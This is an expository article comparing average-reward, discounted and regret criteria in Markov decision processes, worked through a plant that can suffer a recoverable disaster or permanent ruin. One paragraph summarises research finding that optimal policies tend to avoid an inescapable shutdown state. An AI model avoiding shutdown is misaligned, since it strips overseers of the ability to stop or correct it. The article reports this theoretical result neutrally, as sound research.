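# How average-reward and discounted criteria weigh a one-time catastrophic loss

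## What do average reward, discounted value and regret measure?

Average reward and discounted reward are the two standard criteria for judging an agent that makes a series of decisions with no fixed end. Each reduces the agent's rewards to a single number, so that different ways of acting can be ranked. The average-reward criterion uses the mean reward per step over the long run. The discounted criterion adds up all the rewards but gives less weight to later ones. The two can give very different weights to a very large one-time loss. Both come from dynamic programming, the mathematics of decisions made in stages, and are now basic tools of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Researchers who study learning agents also use a third measure, regret, which is how much reward an agent has missed.

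The plain sum of the rewards usually has no finite value. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that infinite totals allow no comparison, since a machine that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite total. Ronald Howard therefore examined the average reward in 1960. In 1962 David Blackwell turned to the discounted sum, which Richard Bellman had studied before him. In the abstract reprinted by Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell treats the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one. This approach also led to the idea of a Blackwell optimal policy, which is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1.

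### The model, and a plant that can have a disaster

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action. The current state and action alone determine the expected reward for that step and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a stationary policy applies the same rule at every step. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that, whether the criterion is average or discounted reward, at least one optimal policy is stationary and involves no randomness.

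Suppose a plant earns 1 per step as long as its operator acts carefully. A careless step causes a disaster that cuts ten successive rewards to −99, starting with the reward for that step. The plant then runs normally and can earn 1 per step again. Each of the ten rewards is 100 lower than normal, so the total loss is 1,000, as much as the plant normally earns in a thousand steps. Written as an MDP, the plant has ten states: normal running and nine repair stages, which follow a fixed order and give the operator no choices. The disaster is a one-time loss, meaning a shortfall that lasts finitely many steps, after which the earlier level of reward is available again.

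Two variants change what follows the careless action. In the *costly upgrade*, the action still brings ten rewards of −99, but the rebuilt plant then earns 1.01 per step for ever. In the *permanent ruin*, the reward falls from 1 to 0 and stays there for ever, without the ten heavy losses.

### Which states come back

A state is transient under a policy if the policy visits it only finitely often, and recurrent if the policy is certain to return to it once there. A state can be transient under one policy and recurrent under another. If the operator is always careful, a plant that starts in the middle of repairs finishes them and never needs them again, so the nine repair stages are transient and normal running is recurrent. If the operator is careless at every opportunity, the plant cycles through all ten states forever, so all ten are recurrent.

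An operator who is careless once and careful ever after follows neither of these stationary policies, because they act differently at different times in the same state, normal running. This behavior is still valid in an MDP, and it is typical of a learner, who may need to make a mistake before learning to avoid it.

An MDP is communicating if every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Yu and Heidt (2026) explain in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that in such a model, some policy can always steer the process back after a poor decision. Their counterexamples are an agent that descends a slope too steep to climb again and one whose risky route irreversibly damages its components. The original plant is communicating, but the variants are not, because neither can return to the original plant. Only the ruin leaves the owner worse off in the long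 run. The ruined plant is therefore a trap, a situation that permanently lowers the best long-run reward the agent can reach.

The diameter of an MDP is the largest expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced it in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* because an agent exploring an unknown environment may enter a bad part of it and need up to that many steps to return to a good one. The ten states of the original plant form a loop, so its diameter is nine, the number of steps from any state to the one just behind it. A communicating MDP always has a finite diameter, but that diameter can be arbitrarily large. The plant would still be communicating if repairs took a million steps.

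### Gain and discounted value

Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, counting from 0, and $\mathbb{E}^\pi_s$ for the expected value when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The gain of the policy is its long-run average reward per step:

$$g^\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_s\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right].$$

The careful operator of the original plant has a gain of 1, and the operator who is careless at every opportunity has a gain of −99. The optimal gain $g^*$ is the highest that any policy achieves. In a communicating MDP, it is the same from every starting state, because an agent that starts in a poor state can first reach a better one. If the ruin is permanent, $g^*$ depends on the starting state. It is 1 while the plant still runs and 0 once the plant is gone.

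Discounted value replaces the average with a weighted sum. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its size:

$$V^\pi_\gamma(s) = \mathbb{E}^\pi_s\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Since the weights shrink geometrically, the sum is finite whenever the rewards are bounded. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. This quantity is also called the effective horizon, because it roughly measures how many steps ahead rewards still carry substantial weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of all the weight, and a reward 100 steps ahead counts for a little over a third of its size. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight keeps shrinking.

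The discount factor has different meanings in different applications. Dewanto and Gallagher list cases in which it describes something real. It can express a preference for earlier rewards, or an interest rate of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ per step, which is about 1% when $\gamma = 0.99$. It can also represent the risk that some outside event ends the process, with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. The expected undiscounted total reward before the end then equals the discounted value, and the process lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. This interpretation fits badly when the agent's own actions affect the chance of termination, as in a plant where carelessness could close the business. Grand-Clément and Petrik observe that in other applications the discount factor is only an artificial parameter that helps an algorithm converge.

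### Bias, and how the two criteria connect

Two policies can have the same gain and still collect different totals. Lewis and Puterman give a simple example in *Bias Optimality*. An agent first chooses between a reward of 100 and a reward of 1, then earns 1 per step either way. Both choices have a gain of 1, but choosing the 100 leaves the agent's total 99 higher after any number of steps.

Bias records that difference. It is the total by which a policy's rewards from a given state exceed or fall short of its gain before it settles down:

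$$h^\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}^\pi_s\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(r_t - g^\pi(s_t)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. Some policies move in a regular cycle, so this running total keeps oscillating, and the definition then uses the long-run average of the running totals. In Lewis and Puterman's example, the bias is 99 for the first choice and 0 for the second. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020) describe gain and bias graphically in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*. As the number of steps grows, a plot of expected total reward against steps approaches a straight line. The gain is the line's slope, and the bias is its intercept, the height at which it would cross the vertical axis. Two policies with equal gain give parallel lines, and the difference between their biases is the vertical distance between the lines.

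Gain and bias also account for nearly all of the discounted value when the discount factor is close to 1. For any stationary policy in a finite MDP,

$$V^\pi_\gamma(s) = \frac{g^\pi(s)}{1-\gamma} + h^\pi(s) + e(\gamma),$$

where the last term also depends on the policy and the state, and vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the formula to Blackwell's paper of 1962. Yu and Heidt describe its first two terms as the start of a Laurent series, a power series that may include negative powers, here of $1-\gamma$. The relation also works in the other direction. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, define the optimal bias as what remains in the limit after subtracting $g^*/(1-\gamma)$ from the best discounted value.

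In the small example, an agent that takes the 100 has a discounted value of $100 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which equals $1/(1-\gamma) + 99$. The gain is 1, the bias is 99, and the last term is exactly zero. If the 100 arrives ten steps later, in place of the 1 due at that step, the gain and bias stay the same because neither depends on when the extra money comes. The discounted value falls to $1/(1-\gamma) + 99\gamma^{10}$. The last term accounts for the difference, which is about −9.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and about −1 when it is 0.999.

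### Regret

Gain, bias and discounted value describe a way of behaving in an environment whose rules the analyst knows. A learner starts without that knowledge, and what it costs to acquire is a natural thing to measure. Regret is the reward an agent missed by comparison with a stated benchmark. In the form that Jaksch and colleagues use for average-reward problems, the regret after $T$ steps is

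$$\text{Regret}(T) = T g^* - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t,$$

that is, $T$ times the optimal gain minus the reward the agent actually collected. Other definitions compare the agent with something else, but this one is the usual starting point.

The benchmark $Tg^*$ is a convenient approximation of the expected total reward of a perfectly informed agent. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) explains that the benchmark is fair because, in a communicating MDP, the difference between the two stays bounded however long the run. Jaksch and colleagues show that this difference is at most on the order of the diameter. Because the match is only approximate, regret can be negative. In Lewis and Puterman's example, an agent that takes the 100 has collected $T + 99$ after $T$ steps, against a benchmark of $T$, so its regret is −99.

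Much of the theory concerns how fast regret grows. If an agent keeps losing a fixed amount per step, its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than that, so that regret per step tends to zero. For example, an agent whose regret after $T$ steps is $\sqrt{T}$ has missed out on a total reward of 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. Boone and Maillard treat sublinear regret as the mark of successful learning, since the agent's play converges to optimal play if and only if its regret is sublinear. Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the regret of their learning algorithm UCRL2 grows no faster than $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, where $D$ is the diameter, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The bound includes the diameter because the agent may need many steps to recover from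 each exploratory mistake.

Gain, discounted value and regret can give different answers to the following questions about the plant, and the answers from discounted value also depend on $\gamma$. If one operator is always careful and another has the disaster once and is careful ever after, how much worse is the second operator's record, if at all? Does it matter whether the disaster comes at the first step or after a million steps? Should an operator who knows about the costly upgrade accept a loss of 1,000 now for an extra 0.01 per step for ever? Is that loss, followed by full recovery, better or worse than the permanent ruin, which never takes more than 1 from any single reward?

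## Why does average reward ignore a loss that ends, and what does an optimal agent then do?

An operator who is always careful collects a total reward of $T$ in $T$ steps. If an operator has the disaster at the very start and is careful from then on, the total after the repairs end is $T - 1{,}000$, and the average reward is $1 - 1{,}000/T$. This average is −99 after 10 steps, −9 after 100, zero after 1,000, 0.9 after 10,000 and 0.999 after a million. It never reaches 1, but the gain is the limit of these averages, which is 1, the same as for the careful operator.

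The general proof is hardly longer. Take two streams of expected rewards, $r_t$ and $r'_t$, that agree at all but finitely many steps, and let $L$ be the total by which the second stream falls short. Once $T$ has passed the last step at which they differ,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r'_t \;=\; \frac{L}{T}.$$

Since $L$ is a fixed number, the difference tends to zero as $T$ grows, so if one average has a limit, the other has the same limit.

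The proof requires only that $L$ be finite. A bigger loss just takes longer to fade. The average comes within 0.001 of normal after a million steps if the loss is 1,000, and after $10^{15}$ steps if it is a trillion. The timing doesn't matter either, since a loss of 1,000 at step one million lowers the average from 1 to about 0.999, and the average then climbs back. One-time windfalls fade in the same way, which is why the 100 in Lewis and Puterman's example did not affect the gain.

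Marcus Hutter used this argument in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), a theory of an ideal learning agent, against making the raw average the agent's goal. In simple environments, an agent that follows any policy for the first $k$ steps and an optimal one afterwards gets the same average reward, whatever the first policy and $k$ are. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise attributes the gain, or average reward, to the infinitely long tail of the rewards, whereas discounted values also include the early ones.

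### Which losses do lower the gain

A loss with a finite total leaves the gain unchanged, and so do some losses with an infinite total. If $L_T$ is the expected loss over the first $T$ steps, the gain falls by the limit of $L_T/T$, so it stays the same whenever $L_T$ grows more slowly than $T$. The table shows the expected average reward for five patterns of loss at the plant.

| Pattern of loss | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps | Gain |
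|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster, at the start | 0 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| Disasters at steps 16, 32, 64 and so on | −5 | 0 | 0.984 | 0.999974 | 1 |
| One repair of random length, infinite on average | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.9986 | 0.999998 | 1 |
| A disaster every 2,000 steps | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 1% chance of permanent ruin at step 1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99001 | 0.99 |

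If disasters keep happening at a steady rate, they lower the gain by their frequency times their size. A loss of 1,000 once every 2,000 steps lowers it by 0.5 per step. The same holds when disasters happen at random. Suppose the operator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being careless at each step of normal running. A full cycle then consists on average of 999 good steps and ten bad ones, so the gain is $(999 - 990)/1{,}009$, or about 0.009. At one chance in a million, the gain is about 0.999. Halving that one-in-a-million rate raises the gain by about 0.0005 per step, but preventing a single disaster does not raise it at all.

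Dewanto and Gallagher give the formula behind this calculation. The gain of a stationary policy is the reward in each state, weighted by the long-run share of steps the process spends there:

$$g^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s} p^\pi(s \mid s_0)\, r^\pi(s).$$

A transient state has a share of zero, so its reward drops out of the sum however bad it is.

A permanent loss lowers the gain by its probability times the drop in reward per step. In the last row of the table, the plant's reward per step has a 1% chance of falling permanently from 1 to 0, so the gain is 0.99. The million good steps before the loss delay its effect on the average but don't reduce it in the limit. The gain of 0.99 is an expected value, since each plant has a 99% chance of averaging 1 in the long run and a 1% chance of averaging 0.

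The date drops out because of the way optimal gains relate to one another. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, work with a pair of optimality equations for models that may contain traps. One of the pair is

$$g^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, g^*(s').$$

The best gain available now equals the best expected gain available one step later. This equation includes neither the step's reward nor any weight for time. If a risky action leads to ruin with probability 0.01, the expected gain after it is 0.99, whether the agent takes the action now or after a billion steps.

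Zurek and Chen call an action gain-dropping if it lowers this expected best gain. They show that such an action always has some chance of reaching a state from which no policy is certain to return. Carelessness in the original plant is therefore not gain-dropping, because repairs always end. Zurek and Chen also prove that any policy in a finite MDP takes a finite expected number of gain-dropping actions. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that number is at most one divided by the smallest possible drop. For example, if an operator keeps taking the 1% risk, each attempt lowers the expected best gain by 0.01. The gain cannot fall below zero, and on average ruin occurs at the hundredth attempt.

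If the plant faces a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent ruin at every step, it runs for a billion steps on average. But ruin is eventually certain, so the gain is 0.

If disasters happen at steps 16, 32, 64 and so on, there are infinitely many of them and their total loss is infinite, but they become rarer. By step $T$ the plant has had at most $\log_2 T - 3$ of them, which is 16 in the first million steps and 26 in the first billion. The accumulated loss grows like the logarithm of $T$, so the average loss per step goes to zero and the gain is still 1.

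That result depends on the disasters staying the same size. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers rewards of 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four and 0 for eight, with each run twice as long as the one before. Full reward returns after every outage, but the average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Because the average has no limit, the stream has no gain in the sense used here, although a stationary policy in a finite MDP always has a gain.

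**Repairs of unlimited expected length.** Suppose the disaster happens once, repairs cost 100 per step, and the probability that they last more than $t$ steps is $1/(t+1)$. Half of all repairs take more than one step and one in a thousand takes more than 999. Every repair ends, but the expected length is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, which is infinite. With $D$ for the length of the repairs, the expected loss by step $T$ is

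$$L_T = 100\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P(D > t).$$

Because recovery is certain, $P(D > t)$ tends to zero, and the average of numbers that tend to zero tends to zero as well. So $L_T/T$ vanishes and the gain stays at 1. The same argument works for any recovery that is certain, provided the loss per step never exceeds some fixed amount. (In a finite MDP with a stationary policy, a certain recovery always has a finite expected length. An infinite one requires infinitely many states or a policy that changes over time.)

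The conclusion fails without the cap on losses. Suppose the loss grows during repairs, reaching $100(t+1)$ at step $t$. The probability that a plant is still under repair falls exactly as fast as the loss grows, so the expected loss is 100 at every step and the gain is −99. Yet every plant recovers, and its own average reward returns to 1.

### Indifference, unlimited prices and endless delay

A policy is gain-optimal if its gain equals the optimal gain from every starting state. In the original plant, the operator can always return to normal running, so the gain is 1 whether the operator avoids the disaster or suffers it once or a thousand times, as long as the disasters stop or their frequency falls toward zero. Under this criterion, the operator has no reason to cause or prevent a disaster.

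Lewis and Puterman describe a warehouse manager who knows that ordering up to a level $S$ whenever stock falls below a level $s$ gives the best possible long-run average cost. The manager could use any other rule for any finite time, then switch to this one, and still achieve the optimal average. This works because the warehouse can recover from bad ordering. If one of the bad rules could bankrupt the business, some finite experiments would worsen the long-run average.

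The rebuilt plant earns 1.01 per step for ever, so accepting the costly upgrade has a gain of 1.01, while declining it has a gain of 1. A gain-optimal agent must therefore accept. The upgrade breaks even after 100,010 steps, but the agent would accept even if that took far longer. For a loss of size $L$ and an improvement of $\delta$ per step, the break-even time is about $L/\delta$, which is finite for every finite $L$ and every $\delta$ above zero. The agent would accept a loss of a trillion in return for an extra millionth per step, which breaks even after about $10^{18}$ steps.

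The agent does take permanent risks into account. If the rebuilding had a 1% chance of ruining the plant for good, the gain from accepting would be $0.99 \times 1.01 = 0.9999$, which is less than 1, so the agent would refuse. At a 0.9% chance the gain would be about 1.0009, and it would accept. The agent weighs permanent losses against permanent improvements by probability and size, and gives both priority over any finite loss. It would go through the disaster a thousand times to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin, because that chance lowers the gain by a billionth and the thousand disasters do not lower it at all.

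For the same reason, a finite delay does not lower the gain. An operator who upgrades at step $k$ forgoes 0.01 for each step of waiting, a finite total of $0.01k$. The gain is 1.01 for every $k$, so there is no latest acceptable date, but never upgrading has a gain of 1. Suppose the operator reconsiders at each step and always waits, because "upgrade now" and "upgrade next step" are equally good. No single postponement lowers the gain still achievable, but the upgrade never happens, so the policy is not gain-optimal.

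A stationary policy with no randomness avoids this failure. It takes the same action at the old plant at every step, so it upgrades immediately or never, and only the immediate upgrade is gain-optimal. A stationary policy that randomizes can still delay for a long time. If it upgrades with a probability of one in a billion at each step, its gain is also 1.01, even though it waits about a billion steps on average before upgrading.

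Hutter accepts that indifference to whether reward comes early or late may be acceptable for an agent with a finite lifetime, but thinks it can be catastrophic for one that lives forever. In his example, an agent receives nothing until it first takes a certain action, which gives a one-time reward of $(k-1)/k$ if taken at step $k$. With a lifetime of $m$ steps, the best time to act is the last step. As $m$ grows, the best time gets later without limit, so an agent that follows the limiting plan waits forever and receives nothing.

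*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a more elaborate version under the heading that immortal agents are lazy, and *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* had already reached the same conclusion. An agent that works $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row may then take $l$ days of holiday, each with a reward of 1. An agent with 110 days to live should work for 10 and rest for 100, and one with 10,100 days should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. Working in shorter spells earns less reward. For example, an agent that repeatedly works two days and takes four off gets a reward on only two thirds of its days. An agent that lives forever keeps working and never takes the holiday.

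These two examples support a narrower claim than they may seem to, because both find the best plan for each finite lifetime and then let the lifetime grow, which is different from maximizing the gain. The holiday problem has a plan with a gain of 1: work one day and rest one, work two and rest four, work three and rest nine, and so on. Someone who maximizes the gain would reject working for ever, which has a gain of zero. But the average criterion sets no deadline. In the single-payment example, it gives no reason even to collect the money, since a single payment leaves the gain at zero.

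### Why the disaster has to lie in a transient state

In the original plant, a stationary policy that is ever careless will be careless repeatedly, so the disaster recurs at a positive rate and its losses reduce the gain. Among stationary policies that start from normal running, only the policy of always taking care is gain-optimal.

The indifference appears when the agent can tell its first opportunity from later ones. Suppose the model's state also records whether the plant has ever had a disaster. "Be careless if there has been no disaster, and careful otherwise" is then a stationary policy. Under this policy, the state of running with a clean record and the stages of the one repair are transient, meaning the plant eventually leaves them for good. All the loss falls in these states, and their long-run share of the steps is zero.

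A recurrent state in a finite chain has a positive share of the steps, because the expected time until the process returns to it is finite and its share is one divided by that time. If the plant returns to the disaster state every million steps on average, cutting the reward there by 1,000 lowers the gain by 0.001. This may not hold in an infinite chain. In a walk along an endless line that goes left or right at the toss of a coin, return to the start is certain but takes infinitely long on average. The walker returns infinitely often, but the share of steps spent there tends to zero, much as it does for the plant with disasters at steps 16, 32 and 64.

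Dewanto and Gallagher call the gain "underselective" when there are transient states, because too many policies tie for the best value even though they act differently and earn different rewards in those states. Their example, adapted from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook, has three states and no randomness. The agent makes one choice, in the leftmost state, and either way ends up in the rightmost state, where it stays forever with a reward of zero. Both policies therefore have a gain of zero, and both earn a total reward of 2, so neither measure separates them. Only the timing of the rewards differs, and one policy is better under every positive discount factor. A finer undiscounted criterion also separates them.

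The same problem affects any task that ends, if the model represents the end as a final state with zero reward. Every policy then has a gain of zero, whether it completes the task well or wrecks the equipment. Policies can also tie at a nonzero gain. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) uses a two-state environment in which every stationary policy has a gain of −1, though the biases differ.

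For tasks that an agent performs repeatedly, Dewanto and Gallagher recommend modeling the repetition by having the final state lead back to a starting state. Losses that looked like one-time events then recur. If the plant's disaster belongs to a start-up procedure that the operator repeats every 100,000 steps, it lowers the average reward by 0.01 per step. Whether a loss affects the gain can thus depend on whether the modeler treats the episode as a single run or as one of many.

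They also claim, too strongly, that when every stationary policy makes all states recurrent, gain optimality is as selective as a criterion can be and coincides with Blackwell optimality. Recurrence stops the gain from overlooking a bad state, but policies with the same gain can still differ in bias. Consider a machine with two states, A and B. State B gives a reward of 2 and leads back to A. In A the agent can receive 0 and move to B, or receive 0.5 and move to B only half the time. Both policies keep returning to both states and have a gain of 1, but the policy that takes the 0.5 has a bias one sixth higher from either state, and a higher discounted value when the discount factor is close to 1. Lewis and Puterman likewise regard bias as a meaningful criterion in models where all states are recurrent.

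This problem matters in practice to people who design algorithms. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (2022), which links these criteria to a control method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead, also criticizes gain optimality for overlooking transients. Yu and Heidt report the consequences in their own learning algorithm, which divides the states into regions, estimates the best average reward in each, and decides whether to stay or move on. After finite time it produces gain-optimal policies, but these can perform poorly on the way to the region where they settle. A route with large losses has the same gain as a route with small losses to the same region. Two other versions, which use more information about rewards along the way, consistently did better in that early phase.

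In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study what optimal policies have in common across many possible reward functions. For average reward, they describe each policy by its recurrent state distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state, which determines the gain. They prove that, for most reward functions in environments with suitable symmetries, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger sets of these distributions. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave offers only one distribution, so these policies tend to avoid it. The theorem covers where agents end up, not how they get there, so an average-optimal agent that avoids shutdown may still pass through a disaster from which it recovers.

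## How does discounting weigh a loss by when it occurs?

A discounting operator multiplies a loss $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. If the plant's disaster begins at step $t$, ten successive rewards each fall 100 below normal, and the discounted cost is

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+9} 100\,\gamma^i = 100\,\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The fraction is slightly less than 10 because the later repair steps count slightly less than the first. The starting date affects the discounted loss only through the factor $\gamma^t$. A permanent ruin that begins at step $t$ lowers every reward from then on by 1, so it reduces the discounted return by $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$.

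| Loss | γ | Starts at step 0 | Starts at step 100 | Starts at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 0.99 | 956 | 350 | 0.04 |
| Disaster | 0.999 | 996 | 901 | 366 |
| Permanent ruin | 0.99 | 100 | 37 | 0.004 |
| Permanent ruin | 0.999 | 1,000 | 905 | 368 |

The discounted loss from an immediate disaster is nearly the full 1,000 with either discount factor. Delaying the disaster by 1,000 steps reduces the loss to a little over a third of that when $\gamma$ is 0.999, and to almost nothing when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

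Under discounting, a loss of any finite size has a negligible effect if it occurs late enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every 229 steps of delay cut the weight of a loss to about a tenth, so a loss of a trillion that is 2,750 steps away reduces the discounted return by less than 1.

Whether the disaster is worse than the ruin also depends on the discount factor. If both start at the same step, the disaster is worse whenever $100(1-\gamma^{10})$ exceeds 1, which happens for $\gamma$ below about 0.999. At 0.99 the disaster is nearly ten times as bad, because all the plant's future output is worth only 100 to the operator. Under average reward, the ruin is always worse.

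The two criteria disagree most about permanent losses that occur late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a ruin 1,000 steps away lowers the discounted return by about 0.004, so the operator would accept it in exchange for one extra unit of reward now. Average reward counts the same ruin in full, as a fall in the gain from 1 to 0. Dewanto and Gallagher give a formula for how far ahead an agent must look before all later reward is worth less than a chosen amount. For the plant's normal rewards and an amount of 1, this distance is 459 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 6,905 steps when it is 0.999. The operator would accept any ruin beyond that distance in exchange for one extra unit of reward now.

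### How patient must an operator be to accept the upgrade?

The costly upgrade brings the ten heavy losses and then an extra 0.01 per step for ever. The operator accepts it if

$$0.01\,\frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} > 100\,\frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad 0.01 > 100\,(\gamma^{-10}-1).$$

An operator who discounts accepts the losses in return for the extra income only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.99999, an effective horizon of roughly 100,000 steps. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the discounted extra income is 9.9 and the discounted losses are 996, so the operator refuses. An operator who maximizes the gain (the average reward per step) accepts.

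In general, the effective horizon must be at least roughly as long as the break-even time. Since that time can be arbitrarily long, no single discount factor below 1 is high enough for every such offer. Hutter gives a similar example from games, where a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

In practice, designers rarely know how high the discount factor needs to be. Dewanto and Gallagher discuss a critical discount factor, above which the optimal policy no longer changes and also maximizes the gain. It was about 0.83 in a small grid-navigation task where they tested Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error. Q-learning found worse policies with lower discount factors and learned more slowly with higher ones. The critical value varied even between tasks of the same family. For the plant with the upgrade on offer,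 it is about 0.99999.

If an operator is patient enough to want the upgrade, upgrading immediately is better than waiting. With $\gamma = 0.999999$, upgrading now is worth about 9,000 after subtracting the losses. Waiting 1,000 steps multiplies that value by $\gamma^{1000}$, or about 0.999, which reduces it by about 9. An operator who discounts therefore won't postpone the upgrade forever, as one who looks only at the gain might.

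### Does the operator keep to the plan?

At step $k$, the operator gives a reward at step $t$ the weight $\gamma^{t-k}$. If a loss comes $d$ steps after a benefit, it has $\gamma^d$ times the benefit's weight, whatever $k$ is. Timing therefore affects the choice only through the delay between them. An operator with $\gamma = 0.99$ who would accept one unit today in exchange for ruin 1,000 steps later also plans to accept the same bargain next year, and does accept it when the time comes.

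The discounted loss from the ruin grows as the ruin approaches. One step before the ruin begins, the loss is 99, and the operator would give up almost that much to prevent it. This is consistent with the operator's earlier preferences. If a repair that requires giving up 50 will be available at that point, the operator plans from the start to make it, since the 50 and the 99 shrink by the same factor when viewed from 999 steps earlier. If no repair will be available, the operator eventually faces a large loss in return for a benefit already used up.

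Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, identify which other weights have this property. They allow an agent to use a different list of weights at each step, and call the scheme time-consistent if the lists always lead to the same choices in future situations. They prove that this happens exactly when each new list is a rescaled copy of the original over the remaining steps. The proof considers two rewards at different dates, sized so that the agent is indifferent between them. If the ratio of the two weights later changes, the agent comes to prefer one reward, and a small adjustment to the rewards then produces a case where the agent reverses its original choice.

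If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the theorem allows only geometric discounting. Moving one step forward in time must multiply every weight by the same number, so each weight must be a fixed fraction of the one before. The economist Robert Strotz had reached this result for continuous time in 1955.

Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $\tau$ steps ahead a weight of $1/(1+\kappa\tau)$ for some positive $\kappa$, fails the test. Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and a shortcut earns 200 at once but causes a loss of 1,000 ten steps later. An operator 100 steps away from the choice values the benefit at about 2 and the loss at about 9, and so plans to refuse. When the choice arrives, the operator values the benefit at 200 and the loss at only about 91, and so accepts. With geometric discounting at a factor of 0.99, the loss outweighs the benefit by about 904 to 200 when the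 choice arrives, and by the same ratio at every earlier step.

The reversals can be much worse. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the current reward and the next one. At each step it can collect a prize and stop, or move on to a slightly larger prize, in the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. It always plans to collect the next prize but moves on again when it gets there, so it never collects any. A geometric discounter with $\gamma = 0.99$ stops when the prize reaches 9/10, because waiting one more step for the next prize is worth exactly the same ($0.99 \times 10/11 = 9/10$).

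Geometric weights guarantee consistency only if the discount factor stays constant. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents whose geometric discount factor changes over time and finds that inconsistency returns. For example, an operator whose factor is 0.999999 today may plan an upgrade for next month. If the factor has dropped to 0.999 by then, the operator will cancel the upgrade.

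### Can the discount factor stand for a chance of survival?

If $1-\gamma$ is the risk that an outside event closes the plant after each reward, the plant collects the reward at step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$. The discounted value is then the expected total of the $N$ rewards before closing, as long as $N$ does not depend on what the operator does:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} P(N>t)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[r_t].$$

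On this reading, a distant disaster counts for little because the plant will probably close before it happens. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the plant has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 steps, and the 0.04 in the table is the loss of 956 from an immediate disaster multiplied by that chance. An operator who knows that the plant will last has no such reason to discount.

**An unknown hazard.** The identity assumes that the operator knows the hazard, or rate of closure. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on a result by the biologist Peter Sozou for a hazard that is constant but unknown. The chance of surviving $t$ steps is then an average of exponential curves. If the operator's beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean $k$, that average is exactly $1/(1+kt)$, the hyperbolic weight.

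Uncertainty about the hazard gives late losses much more weight. With a known hazard of 0.01 per step, the plant has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 1,000 steps. If 0.01 is only the mean of the operator's beliefs about the hazard, the chance is one in eleven, because the hazard may be very low. The disaster at step 1,000 then counts as a loss of about 90 instead of less than 0.05. Permanent ruin counts as an infinite loss whenever it occurs, since the sum of the weights $1/(1+kt)$ is infinite.

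An uncertain hazard does not by itself cause preference reversals, although Fedus and colleagues connect them with hyperbolic weights. An operator who has survived 1,000 steps has evidence that the hazard is low. Updating on that evidence divides the mean hazard from the previous example by eleven, to about 0.0009, and rescales all the remaining weights by the same factor, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. Reversals appear if the operator returns to the original beliefs at every step, ignoring the evidence of survival. With a known constant hazard, the operator learns nothing from surviving. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that the exponential is the only survival curve without memory.

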